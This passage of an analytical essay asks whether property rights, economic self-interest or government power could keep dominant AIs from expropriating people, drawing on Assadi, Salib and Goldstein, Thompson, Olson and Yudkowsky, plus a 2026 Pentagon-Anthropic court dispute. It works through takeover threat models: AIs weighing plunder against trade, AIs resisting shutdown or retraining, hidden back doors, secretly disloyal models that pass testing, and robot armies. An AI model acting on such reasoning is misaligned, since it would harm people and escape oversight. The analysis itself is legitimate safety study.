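Whom the AI answers to also matters, because the 60% might contain factions. The directors and shareholders of a dominant firm could distrust one another and want courts to settle their quarrels. A dominant state has officials, and *The Administrative Foundations of Self-Enforcing Constitutions* suggests that past rulers were often limited by the administrators they needed to carry out policy, rather than by citizens at large. Obedient AI administrators would remove that limit. A single AI that answered to no human would have no factions to restrain it.

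### Alaska and the fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi uses similar reasoning to propose that AIs be allowed to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if they overthrew the legal system. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib have made a similar proposal, but theirs assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. Assadi's is meant to work even if people do nothing but live off their assets.

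Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks other Americans leave Alaskans alone partly because they care about them, but mainly because seizing their property would make everyone else wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, as Russians did after the Bolsheviks confiscated their property. Divided among some 340 million other Americans, Alaska's property would come to about $3,000 each, a small gain compared with that risk.

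On this account, property does not depend on affection or shared values. Assadi considers an AI that wants only paperclips. It could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, or it could join a revolt that might fail. If there are many AIs and none can win alone, working and investing may well get it more paperclips, because it is safer.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan questioned the comparison. A Californian can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place, he argued, but an AI that does useful work might not see itself in a human who does none. The AIs could rob everyone who was useless and no one else. Assadi replied that an AI that is useful today will probably be obsolete one day and will want to keep its savings, so it would not want a rule that the useless lose their property.

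This reply works only if AI progress continues long after people have stopped being useful, so that each generation of AIs expects a better one to follow. If owners could upgrade old AIs indefinitely, the AIs would have less to fear. Assadi asked why people could not be upgraded too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to improve, because designers can build them with upgrades in mind.

How much fear the AIs would need depends on how much people own. Suppose that AIs own a share *s* of all wealth, and that they could take the rest and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/s. If the theft also created a probability *p* that an AI would later lose everything, it would be better off leaving people alone if

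p > 1 − s

If people owned 5% of all wealth, a 5% risk would be about enough to protect them. If they owned 90%, the risk would have to be above 90%. This calculation leaves out the cost of fighting and the damage to the economy, both of which favour restraint. But it suggests that the fear of being next protects people best when they own little. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property anyway, by earning more than people and investing the income. That fear would protect people much less in the world Trammell and Patel describe, where people still own nearly everything.

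Filan also raised the case of AIs so advanced that they would never become obsolete. He supposed they made up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher pay if they saw people lose their property. Filan pointed out that the advanced AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck the computers first. He also thought small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple jobs.

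A strike hurts the powerful only while they need the strikers, so this answer hardly applies to an AI that could do all the work itself. Assadi accepts this in his post, where he says that an AI able to kill everyone and rebuild the economy alone would have "no instrumental reason not to steal everything".

Having many AIs also brings a risk. Filan suggested that each might have a 0.5% chance of trying some expropriation, and that one success could set off others. If the AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is about 10% with 20 AIs and 63% with 200. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AIs might police one another to protect the system. They would have good reason to do so as long as they saw theft from people as a threat to themselves.

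### Property rights for AIs only

AIs might see no such threat if they kept property law among themselves and left people out, as *If Anyone Builds It* expects. People would then be in the position of Hume's weak creatures.

By the argument from mutual inspection, such a theft might not frighten other AIs. Robbing people sets a bad precedent because onlookers know only that the robber has broken a promise about property, and they have to guess which promise it will break next. If AIs could read one another's minds, one AI could check that another steals from people but never from AIs. Inspection would therefore reduce the risk, *p*, in the sum above. If *p* fell to 1%, the AIs would gain from robbing people as long as people owned more than 1% of all wealth.

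AIs that could not yet understand each other's designs might redesign themselves to be easier to check. The book *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people are unlikely to be able to take part, because they probably could not tell an honest design from a deceptive one.

Assadi replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to make deals, because they hide information to gain an advantage and because they have commitment problems. He does not expect inspection to remove either problem completely. Today's AIs are neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to the AIs themselves, so letting another party inspect a copy would prove only a limited amount. Two AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", a third AI that enforces their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it that a less sophisticated partner might not find.

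Assadi's point about opacity is sound for current systems, but he weakens it elsewhere. In his post, he writes that it is not completely clear that sharing a network's internals gives AIs an advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. But when Filan said in the interview that the study of AI systems' internals was ahead of human neuroscience, Assadi agreed that it was "for sure better". AIs working on the problem could widen that lead. They would need to inspect each other only well enough to distinguish an AI that would steal only from humans from one that would steal from AIs too.

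His other reply is that the AIs may not form a single group. If they differed widely in their ability to make and check agreements, the less able would have reason to worry about any rule that protected only the most able. He also doubts that superior skill at coordination leads to theft. Amazon has far more sophisticated legal and technical arrangements than a man selling ice cream on a beach, but it leaves his stall alone. However, both live under a government that could punish Amazon, so the example shows only that weak parties are safe when someone enforces the law for them. Whether anyone would do so in an economy dominated by AI is the question in dispute.

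Animals are a harder case for Assadi. He borrows Grace's idea that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, even though they might be useful for cleaning pipes. People can talk to AIs, so trade would be possible. Filan objected that animals plainly don't want to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't respect a rule against killing either, and that few people have ever worried about how a later, stronger species would judge their example. AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming. That is a real difference, though an AI that could inspect its successors or help design them might have little to worry about.

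Grace thinks a sharp line between people and AIs is dangerous. It lets the strong act together without plotting, because each can guess which side the others will take. It also makes the robbery look like a special case, so the robbers worry less about setting a precedent. She would prefer many kinds of machines and human-machine mixtures, all under the same laws. Separate legal systems for people and AIs would be the worst arrangement.

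Assadi similarly concludes that if AIs worked alongside people in many organisations, a conflict might set one mixed group against another rather than all AIs against all humans. He thinks that denying AIs rights would itself divide them from humans by giving them a common grievance. Property rights would remove that grievance, but a register that recorded whether each owner was human or an AI would still show who belonged to each group.

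### What each side needs from the pace of progress

Assadi's argument works only if AIs earn wages, buy assets and come to rely on courts before they are strong enough to do without people. He expects this order because AI abilities are uneven. An AI may beat most programmers in competitions and still struggle to book a flight, so for a while people and AIs need each other. His examples come from the models of late 2025 and are already dated, but the argument requires only that some human skills stay useful long enough for AIs to come to rely on these institutions.

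The main threat to this timetable is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates into an explosion if *r* is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. He thinks the historical evidence gives about even odds that *r* has been above 1. But past progress also benefited from more chips and new data, while a sudden explosion would have to rely on AI-generated data and existing chips. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5% to 10%.

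That estimate is largely a judgement, since he acknowledges that measurements of *r* are extremely noisy. Much of his overall optimism depends on the estimate. In the interview, he put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at 5% to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He said a big part of the remaining risk came from one AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, quickly outgrowing the rest of the economy.

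*If Anyone Builds It* depends less on the pace of progress. A fast rise by one AI would settle the question, but according to the supplement, it is hard to say whether that will happen. The case for AI-only property also works if progress is slow, provided that AIs eventually learn to verify one another and people cannot take part. It requires a large gap in ability in the end, however long that takes to develop.

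Power can become concentrated even if AI rises slowly. Assadi thought that one AI rising slowly and twenty rising fast were both worse than many rising slowly, but not as bad as one rising fast. The slow rise of a single AI would at least give others time to notice and act. But if its share of power grew from 30% to 60% over forty years and nobody stopped it, the others would be as unable to punish it as if the change had taken a week.

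## What an AI that nobody could punish would leave to others

Self-interest can keep a strong party from taking everything, even when nobody can punish it. A landlord who stripped a building of its pipes and doors would gain some scrap metal but lose the rent. Similarly, an AI that depended partly on what people produce might leave them enough to keep producing it. Economists have worked out when this kind of self-interest protects the weak, first under dictators and more recently under AI.

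### The bandit who stays

Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) gives the standard account. Roving bandits take everything they find, because whatever they leave will go to the next gang. Villagers soon stop producing more than they can eat or hide, so there is little left to steal. Both sides can gain if one bandit settles, drives out the others and takes a regular share as tax. His revenue then depends on how much the villagers produce, which Olson calls an encompassing interest, so he also gains by providing order and other public goods that raise output.

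Suppose output is 100 without taxes and falls by one for each percentage point of tax. A tax of 80% would bring in only 16, because output would fall to 20. The bandit does best with a tax of 50%, which brings in 25.

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1998, first published in 1996) compares such a ruler with a ruling majority that also earns income in the market. The majority taxes less, because a tax that shrinks the economy also cuts the majority's own earnings. In the example above, a ruling group that earned a quarter of all market income would choose a tax of 33%, and one that earned half would choose no tax.

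This result holds only if the tax also falls on the ruling group's own businesses, so it doesn't show that an AI with most of the world's output would be a mild ruler. Such an AI could tax everyone else and exempt itself. It would then face the bandit's calculation, unless its factories needed what the others made.

A settled bandit who expects to lose power soon behaves much like a roving one. According to Olson, he gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more today than the tax it would yield during the rest of his rule. If a factory is worth £100 million and pays £8 million a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last twenty years will tax it and one who expects to last five will seize it. Olson thought that this incentive, along with uncertainty about succession, explained why autocracies rarely do well economically for more than a generation. The same problem could affect a chief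 executive or head of government who controlled a dominant AI. An AI that answered to no human would not need an heir, though it might expect a newer AI to replace it.

The economist Tyler Cowen has never found Olson's distinction fully convincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), he objects that much of the argument treats the settled bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, when real ones have included Stalin and Mao, who held power for decades and caused enormous famines. The objection is serious for an AI that answers to a state, because the state's leaders may care more about ideology or personal security than about revenue. It is less clear how far it applies to an AI with aims of its own, which might pursue a very strange goal and still do so efficiently.

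### Sanctions, rivals and payment in advance

The economist Henry Thompson (2025) relies on this last point in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. To make them it needs zinc, which people own and which it can either buy or steal. Thompson then considers a series of cases in which people are weaker each time.

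In his first case, governments can still punish the AI, for instance with fines, limits on electricity and computing power, or the loss of a bond it has posted for good behaviour. The AI would rather steal than trade, unless it expects to be punished, so its choice depends on whether people would carry out the threat. Suppose that a theft costs them £10 million. If punishing the AI costs £6 million, they will do it, so the AI buys its zinc. If punishing it costs £15 million, they will let the theft go. The AI can predict this, so it gets away with thefts that cost people less than the punishment would. The game has only one round, so it may understate people's ability to deter theft, since a victim who expects more thefts may punish the first at a loss.

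Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI, but that equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas. People can move part of their zinc business to a rival that takes less. If the local AI ever takes everything, they leave for good. An AI that is patient enough will take only as much as they will tolerate. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

This protection depends on having movable property. A software firm might transfer its work to another AI's territory in a day, but someone who owns a flat can't move the flat. Thompson also notes that the AIs might collude, which would leave people with nowhere better to go. The same is true by definition when one AI dominates.

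Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no reason to care about future production, so it will steal any stock it finds. But it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. People can mine just enough for themselves and wait for the AI to pay in advance for more. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

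The AI must wait for its zinc, so it pays only if it is patient enough. Let E be the value of the zinc it buys, I the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and β the value today of one unit received on delivery. It pays if

β ≥ I / E

If the zinc is worth 20 to the AI and the alternative is worth 15, β must be at least 0.75. If β is lower, the AI ignores people, and they live at subsistence level.

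Withholding work protects only what people have yet to make. Land, houses, mines and savings already exist, so a retired teacher with a flat and a bond has nothing to withhold. For the threat to work, the AI also has to pay with something it can't take back later, such as medical treatment, and enough people have to hold back their output at the same time. The case therefore gives some hope to workers whose skills the AI needs, but very little to people who live off their property.

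### One AI without rivals

Thompson's remaining case is the closest to coercive dominance. In it, one AI has no rivals, people cannot leave, and no punishment works. Each year the AI can either tax people and leave them enough to keep producing, or take everything. If it takes everything, people have less reason to produce, and the AI collects less in every later year.

Let S be the gain from taking everything once, T the yearly take from taxing, and s the yearly take after plunder. The discount factor δ is the value the AI places today on one unit that it will receive in a year. A δ close to 1 means that it is very patient. If it taxes for ever, its income is worth

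T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

If it plunders, it gets S at once and s in each later year:

S + δs / (1 − δ)

Taxing is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Then δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67, for the AI to tax rather than plunder. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and plundering 190, so the AI taxes. At 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110, so it plunders.

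A threshold of 0.67 corresponds to an interest rate of 50% a year, so most long-lived planners would easily meet it. An AI that valued a unit next year at 0.95 of a unit today would choose to tax even with an almost 30% chance of being overthrown each year. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He concludes that a dominant AI would probably be a "rational autocrat" rather than a ravager.

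A long life doesn't guarantee a high discount factor, because the AI could invest any resources it took now. If it can double its capital in a year, as Forethought considered possible soon after AI reached human level, a unit that arrives next year is worth only half a unit today. With the figures above, a δ of 0.5 makes plunder the better choice, even for an AI that expects to live for ever. The tax would have to grow about as fast as the AI's investments to offset this discounting, and that seems unlikely if people produce the taxed output without much help from AI.

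Even when the condition holds, "taxing" may understate what the AI would do. Thompson says his reasoning also covers slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education if that raised what it could extract from them. It would avoid pointless cruelty, but the people it owned would have no property for a court to protect.

### What patience cannot fix

Thompson assumes that the AI collects less each year after plunder (s) than it would by taxing (T). This is reasonable if the AI needs people to run the mines, but a highly capable AI might run them better itself. It would also save the food, land and energy that the miners had used.

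Suppose that s is 45 and the other figures stay the same. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (100 − 40) / (100 − 45) ≈ 1.09

No discount factor can be that high, because a unit next year is never worth more than a unit today in this model. So the AI plunders however patient it is. Patience now makes matters worse for the owners. At a δ of 0.9, plunder is worth 505 to the AI and taxing 400, a difference of 105. At 0.99, the difference is 555.

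Thompson says the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. His model supports this only when s is below T. Above T, a far-sighted AI plunders too.

The comparison applies to each asset separately. An AI might take the power stations, which it can use better than people do, and leave people their vegetable gardens. It would also treat people who produce things differently from people who only own assets. If it seized a working engineer's income, the engineer might do less engineering. Taking a pensioner's shares in a fully automated factory would not reduce output, unless the engineer heard of it and stopped saving. The people in Trammell and Patel's scenario live mostly off such shares, so they would depend heavily on this indirect effect.

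An AI that needed nothing from people could still ruin them by accident, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people might pay it to stop, if the terms were easy enough to set and enforce. It is hard to see what they could offer such an AI, and they couldn't enforce the deal against one that nobody could punish.

### Comparative advantage and the price of sunlight

Thompson defends his assumption in a footnote, arguing that even if an AI were better than people at making zinc, its computing power might be worth more in other work, such as designing tiny machines. The AI would then gain by leaving zinc production to people.

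The economist David Ricardo used the principle of comparative advantage to explain international trade. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, illustrate it with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. An accountant would take a full hour but charge only $300, so she hires him. An AI might likewise hire people to look after its computers while it did work it valued more.

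Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning proves much less than people who use it suppose. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines AIs that build collectors around the Sun. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so the AIs would lose almost no energy by leaving a gap for it. But the same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. The stranger couldn't get the $77 by selling him a biscuit either, unless Arnault thought the biscuit was worth more than that and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere.

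Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's arithmetic. In his example, one country is faster than another at making both hot dogs and buns, yet trade still cuts its working time from 26 hours to 25 and the slower country's from 50 hours to 45. But the example depends on the assumption that both countries go on existing whether or not they trade. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but owners sent many to the glue factory because their work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

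Comparative advantage shows why trading can be better than ignoring each other, but not that it is better than taking the other side's land. Suppose that a farm worker's labour is worth 10 a day to an AI, and the field that feeds him would be worth 12 a day under solar panels. The AI gains more by clearing the field than by employing him, even if it paid him nothing. If the field would be worth only 4 under panels, the AI gains more by hiring him at any wage below 6. In Thompson's terms, s is larger than T for the first field and smaller than T for the second.

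Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. They argue that an AI short of advanced computer chips could gain by employing people, who don't need such chips to live. It could pay them in energy or medicines. An AI short of energy would have the opposite incentive, because people use energy too. They expect such an AI to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They think a more powerful AI might have fewer shortages, perhaps because it had invented working fusion reactors. Yudkowsky expects that the AI would always find a use for a little more energy. So their disagreement with him is partly about what would run short, which theory alone can't settle.

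Those who expect trade to continue can answer that ordinary workers earn far more than $77 from billionaires, and that many weakly armed countries trade in peace with strong ones. On this view, the strong usually trade because it leaves them better off than fighting. AIs will appear in a world that already has contracts and property, which they can use to get rich. And people might not need to be efficient to find work. Some shoppers buy Amish crafts for their novelty, and in a huge economy even a tiny demand for human work could pay well.

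These replies are much stronger for a world of many AIs than for one dominant AI. In both examples, as with Amazon and the ice-cream seller, others could punish the stronger side. Nobody could punish a coercively dominant AI, though it might still lose something by fighting. The demand for human work depends on whose tastes count. If the AI answers to a firm or a state, the people who control it may well want human musicians and waiters, but an AI that answers to no human might not want any.

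Yudkowsky's comparison deliberately leaves out generosity. One commenter on his post instead compared humanity to the founder of a tiny company that made $77 a year until Arnault took it over and built it into his fortune. The founder now asks for a pension of $77 a year. Many people would expect Arnault to agree, but the founder would be relying on Arnault's decency rather than his self-interest, and the AIs Yudkowsky describes lack decency.

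### Contracts as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein's main argument is about why people and AIs might fight even when both would lose by it. AI companies own their systems and can shut down or retrain any that pursue the wrong goals. An AI with its own goals therefore has a reason to resist, and if people expect this, they have a reason to strike first. The two represent the situation with these payoffs, the AIs' first and the humans' second:

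| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 rather than 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other stays peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

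A promise not to delete AIs would do little to help. It makes AIs better off and people worse off, so people would be tempted to withdraw it. People may also be unable to make it generous enough. Suppose a one-sided attack gains the attacker 3,999 instead of 5,000. To persuade the AIs to submit, people would have to give them at least 1,000 of their gains, leaving people with at most 2,999. People would do better to leave the AIs alone and get 3,000, but then the AIs would attack.

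Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A pact between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it, but courts could still enforce small contracts. For example, people might sell an AI some computing time in return for a new vaccine, and if either side failed to deliver, a court could order that side to pay. Without enforcement, a buyer who keeps both the goods and the money gets a payoff of 5, compared with 3 for an honest trade. A court order and legal costs reduce the cheat's payoff to 2, so both sides prefer to trade honestly. Property rights matter because an AI would have no reason to trade if its owner could take whatever it earned.

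Each trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack ends trade that could otherwise continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so peace is the better choice for both as long as each expects the other to keep it. If one side expects an attack, its best reply is still to attack first. Rights for AIs might also help by showing that people intend to trade.

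The two leave out discounting and say that it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only up to a point, because with a discount factor of δ per trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ). This exceeds the 5,000 gained by attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the series is worth just 3,000, and attacking is worth more. Parties that traded daily would meet the threshold if they valued a unit next year at about 0.8 units today or more, which is quite possible. Parties that traded once a year would need almost perfect patience. These figures are only illustrations, and if each trade were worth 300, the threshold would fall to 0.94.

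The argument was not meant for an AI that could easily win a war. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview about the paper, Filan suggested that the prisoner's dilemma would disappear if one side knew it could win. Salib agreed that the AI "can't be too strong", but added that a victory that badly damaged the winner might still be worse than peace. The paper says "We are dead either way" of AIs that have nothing to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade.

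A coercively dominant AI doesn't quite fit that description, because its victory might still destroy much that it wants. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side expects to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave them more. Suppose instead that the AI has a 99% chance of winning. It expects 79.2% from war and people expect 0.8%, so both would prefer any peaceful split that left people with between 0.8% and 20.8%. If the war would destroy only 1% of resources, that range shrinks to about 1% to 2%.

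So a dominant AI may still prefer peace, but how much it would concede to people depends on how much damage they could do while losing. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs far more than people. The system would have to survive the AI's attempts to disable it. This calculation also covers only one moment, so an AI that expected people to be able to do less damage next year could accept a fair split now and break it later.

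### Why restraint is not yet the rule of law

Thompson's condition predicts when a dominant AI will show restraint, but it doesn't give anyone a right to that restraint. If circumstances change and the AI gains more from plunder, taxpayers can't go to court to stop it.

The difference affects how people behave even while the AI is restrained. Suppose someone can spend 60 to set up a workshop that will produce goods worth 100 within the year. The AI would willingly promise a tax of 20, which would leave the owner a profit of 20. Once the goods are ready, though, it could take all 100. The owner expects this and doesn't build the workshop. In this simple example of the commitment problem, the AI and the owner each miss out on 20.

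In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why bargaining doesn't solve such problems. Ronald Coase had argued that people who can easily bargain and enforce contracts will find a deal that avoids waste, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. If this worked in politics, a dictator and his subjects would agree on good policies and share the gains. Acemoglu argues that it doesn't because nobody can enforce the agreement against the ruler. A ruler can't bind himself to keep a promise while he retains power. If he gives up power in return for a pension, his former subjects can't bind themselves to keep paying it. Both sides may therefore stay with an arrangement that makes them poorer.

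Repetition can replace the missing enforcer to some extent. If one broken promise ended all future investment, the AI would keep its tax at 20 as long as

20 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100

This requires a δ of at least 0.8. With a tax of 35, the threshold would be only 0.65, but the owner's profit would fall to 5. A promise of a lower tax is harder to believe because the AI gets less by keeping it and just as much by breaking it.

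A ruler can sometimes do better by accepting real limits. Thompson thinks even an AI hostile to human interests might adopt a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair hearing before it took anything. It would gain if the extra output people produced under these limits was worth more to it than the freedom it gave up. Historians and economists have long explained some early parliaments this way, and the English crown found it easier to borrow after accepting Parliament's control in 1688.

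A coercively dominant AI, however, could set up a court and then ignore its rulings. To make any limit on itself enforceable, the AI would have to give others the power to stop it, and it would then no longer be coercively dominant. Otherwise, only its own design could make it keep its commitments.

It would also have less to gain from such limits than human rulers had. Secure owners may become rich enough to threaten whoever protects them. South Korea's dictators developed an economy that eventually led to their fall from power. A ruler who lives entirely off taxes might take that risk. If secure property doubled his subjects' output, and so his income, he would gain on average from granting it as long as his chance of losing everything was below 50%.

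Now suppose that an AI makes 98% of world output itself and takes half of the 2% that people make, which gives it 99% in all. If secure property doubled what people make, the AI's income would rise from 99% to 100% of the original world output. Binding itself to secure that gain would leave the AI better off only if the chance of losing everything as a result stayed below 1%. An AI therefore has most to gain from binding itself early, while it still gets much of what it wants from people. The limits would have to keep working after that was no longer true.

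## Could a government still bind a firm that dominated the economy?

A dominant AI would have the most reason to accept limits early, which is also when a government can still impose them on a private firm. Every leading AI company operates in a country with an army and has none of its own. The inconsistency objection holds only if a firm can escape the government's power as its share of the economy grows. The law could also fail if the government seized the firm from its owners before it could escape.

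### What a state holds over a firm

Governments seldom need soldiers to control a company. Bostrom describes how the United States controls the private firms that make its weapons. The government is their main customer, decides which employees may see secrets and what technology foreigners may see, and has its own staff in the factories to check production. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company fill government orders first and reveal what its products can do. It can also block foreign investors or restrict their voting rights.

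The state has other powers over every firm. Courts can order a firm to pay damages, and officials can take the money from its bank account. Regulators can ban a product, and a government can break a company up, as the United States did with Standard Oil. An AI company also needs data centres. These stand on land that some state polices, and they usually draw power from a grid that the state could cut off. As a last resort, the government can send in armed officers.

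### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government used some of these powers against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without those restrictions.

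Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to defence.

The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the Pentagon as a customer. Its main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 0.15% of its revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate. But Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its income from defence contractors and similar clients by at least half, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

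Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled for the company on almost all its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

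On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on the second statute, by two votes to one. CCIA, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, describes the judges' disagreement in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority thought the statute covers a supplier who restricts how the government can use a product, whatever the supplier's motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. The two courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The majority found that Hegseth had not violated it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

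On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The dispute is good evidence that in 2026 the law still bound both sides. Anthropic's only way to resist was to go to court, and the government obeyed a temporary order from Judge Lin for more than five months while it fought the case. The dispute is weaker evidence that the law could bind a dominant firm, because Hegseth's threat depended on having many other vendors, as he told Anthropic he did. Even so, the government found it hard to do without the company. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries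 wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, according to news reports that the judge cited, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use the company's new model, Mythos.

If only one firm had advanced AI, a government that banned the firm would give up the technology, so it would have more reason to compel the firm or seize it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon by arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of an essential AI keeps control over lawful uses of it. This argument would apply even more strongly to a firm that was the only supplier.

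The government has also relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September AI companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Because the commitments are voluntary, a government would have to use its other powers to hold a company to them.

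### The order in which these powers might fail

The state would probably lose its power as a customer first. A government can hurt a firm by leaving if it buys a tenth of the firm's output, but not if it buys only a thousandth. The ban on military contractors using the firm would also lose its force. Contractors can drop one AI supplier among several, but if a single firm made most of what they needed, many would rather give up their military work.

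Licences and regulations might be the next controls to fail, because drafting a rule takes months. Bostrom compares the problem to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by issuing regulations. He suggests that officials could work inside the firm or sit on a board that monitors it continuously. That would help only if they understood what they were monitoring, and they might have to ask the firm's own AI to explain it.

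Court orders would bind the firm as long as officials could collect on them. A firm that holds its money in ordinary banks can't easily avoid paying a judgment, but officials might hesitate to enforce one if their own work depended on the firm. If a tax office ran on the firm's AI, for example, the firm could shut it down. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) warns that AI companies could carry out the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to critical software.

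A government's control of land and electricity would be harder to escape. A firm would need its own power stations and chip factories, with robots to repair them, in places that no police force could reach. Until then, a government could punish the firm by switching it off, but if the firm made 60% of the country's output, a one-month shutdown would cost the country about 5% of a year's output. A government might accept that loss to stop a coup, but it would be unlikely to do so to collect an unpaid bond.

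A firm that dominated the economy could escape the law in small matters long before it could win a war against the state, because the only punishment left would be too drastic to use. Similarly, people in Thompson's model let a theft go when punishing it would cost more than the theft did. The state could make small violations easier to punish by preparing milder penalties, for example by making sure that it could take over a single data centre and keep the others running.

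A government would normally lose its superiority in force last, because a private firm would have to build an army, as the East India Company did, without its home government stopping it. Building one quickly would help. If the firm's robots started with 1% of the national army's strength and doubled every month, they would match it in less than seven months. Most legislation takes longer than that, but a police raid could happen much sooner, so much would depend on whether anyone noticed the factories making the robots.

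If the army itself ran on the firm's AI, force might fail first instead, and nobody would know until the government tried to use it. The Pentagon warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no support for this fear in the record. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that once the military has a model, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it to do. To change anything, Anthropic would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test first.

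Governments can avoid one kind of dependence on the firm by insisting on fixed copies of its AI models that run on machines they control. This would not protect an army if the firm had secretly trained a model to be disloyal and testing did not reveal it. The army would also still depend on the firm for better models.

If the AI answered to no human, several of these powers would fail at once, and the government could rely only on force and its control over the supply of electricity and chips.

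### From the first project to a world government

In its note on AGI and world government, Forethought considers how the first organisation to build AGI might end up ruling the world without planning to. Someone must decide whom the AGI obeys when its instructions are unclear or need changing, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If the AGI then quickly improved itself until it was far more capable than people, the board would have an enormous lead over everyone else. That lead could become a decisive strategic advantage unless others acted quickly.

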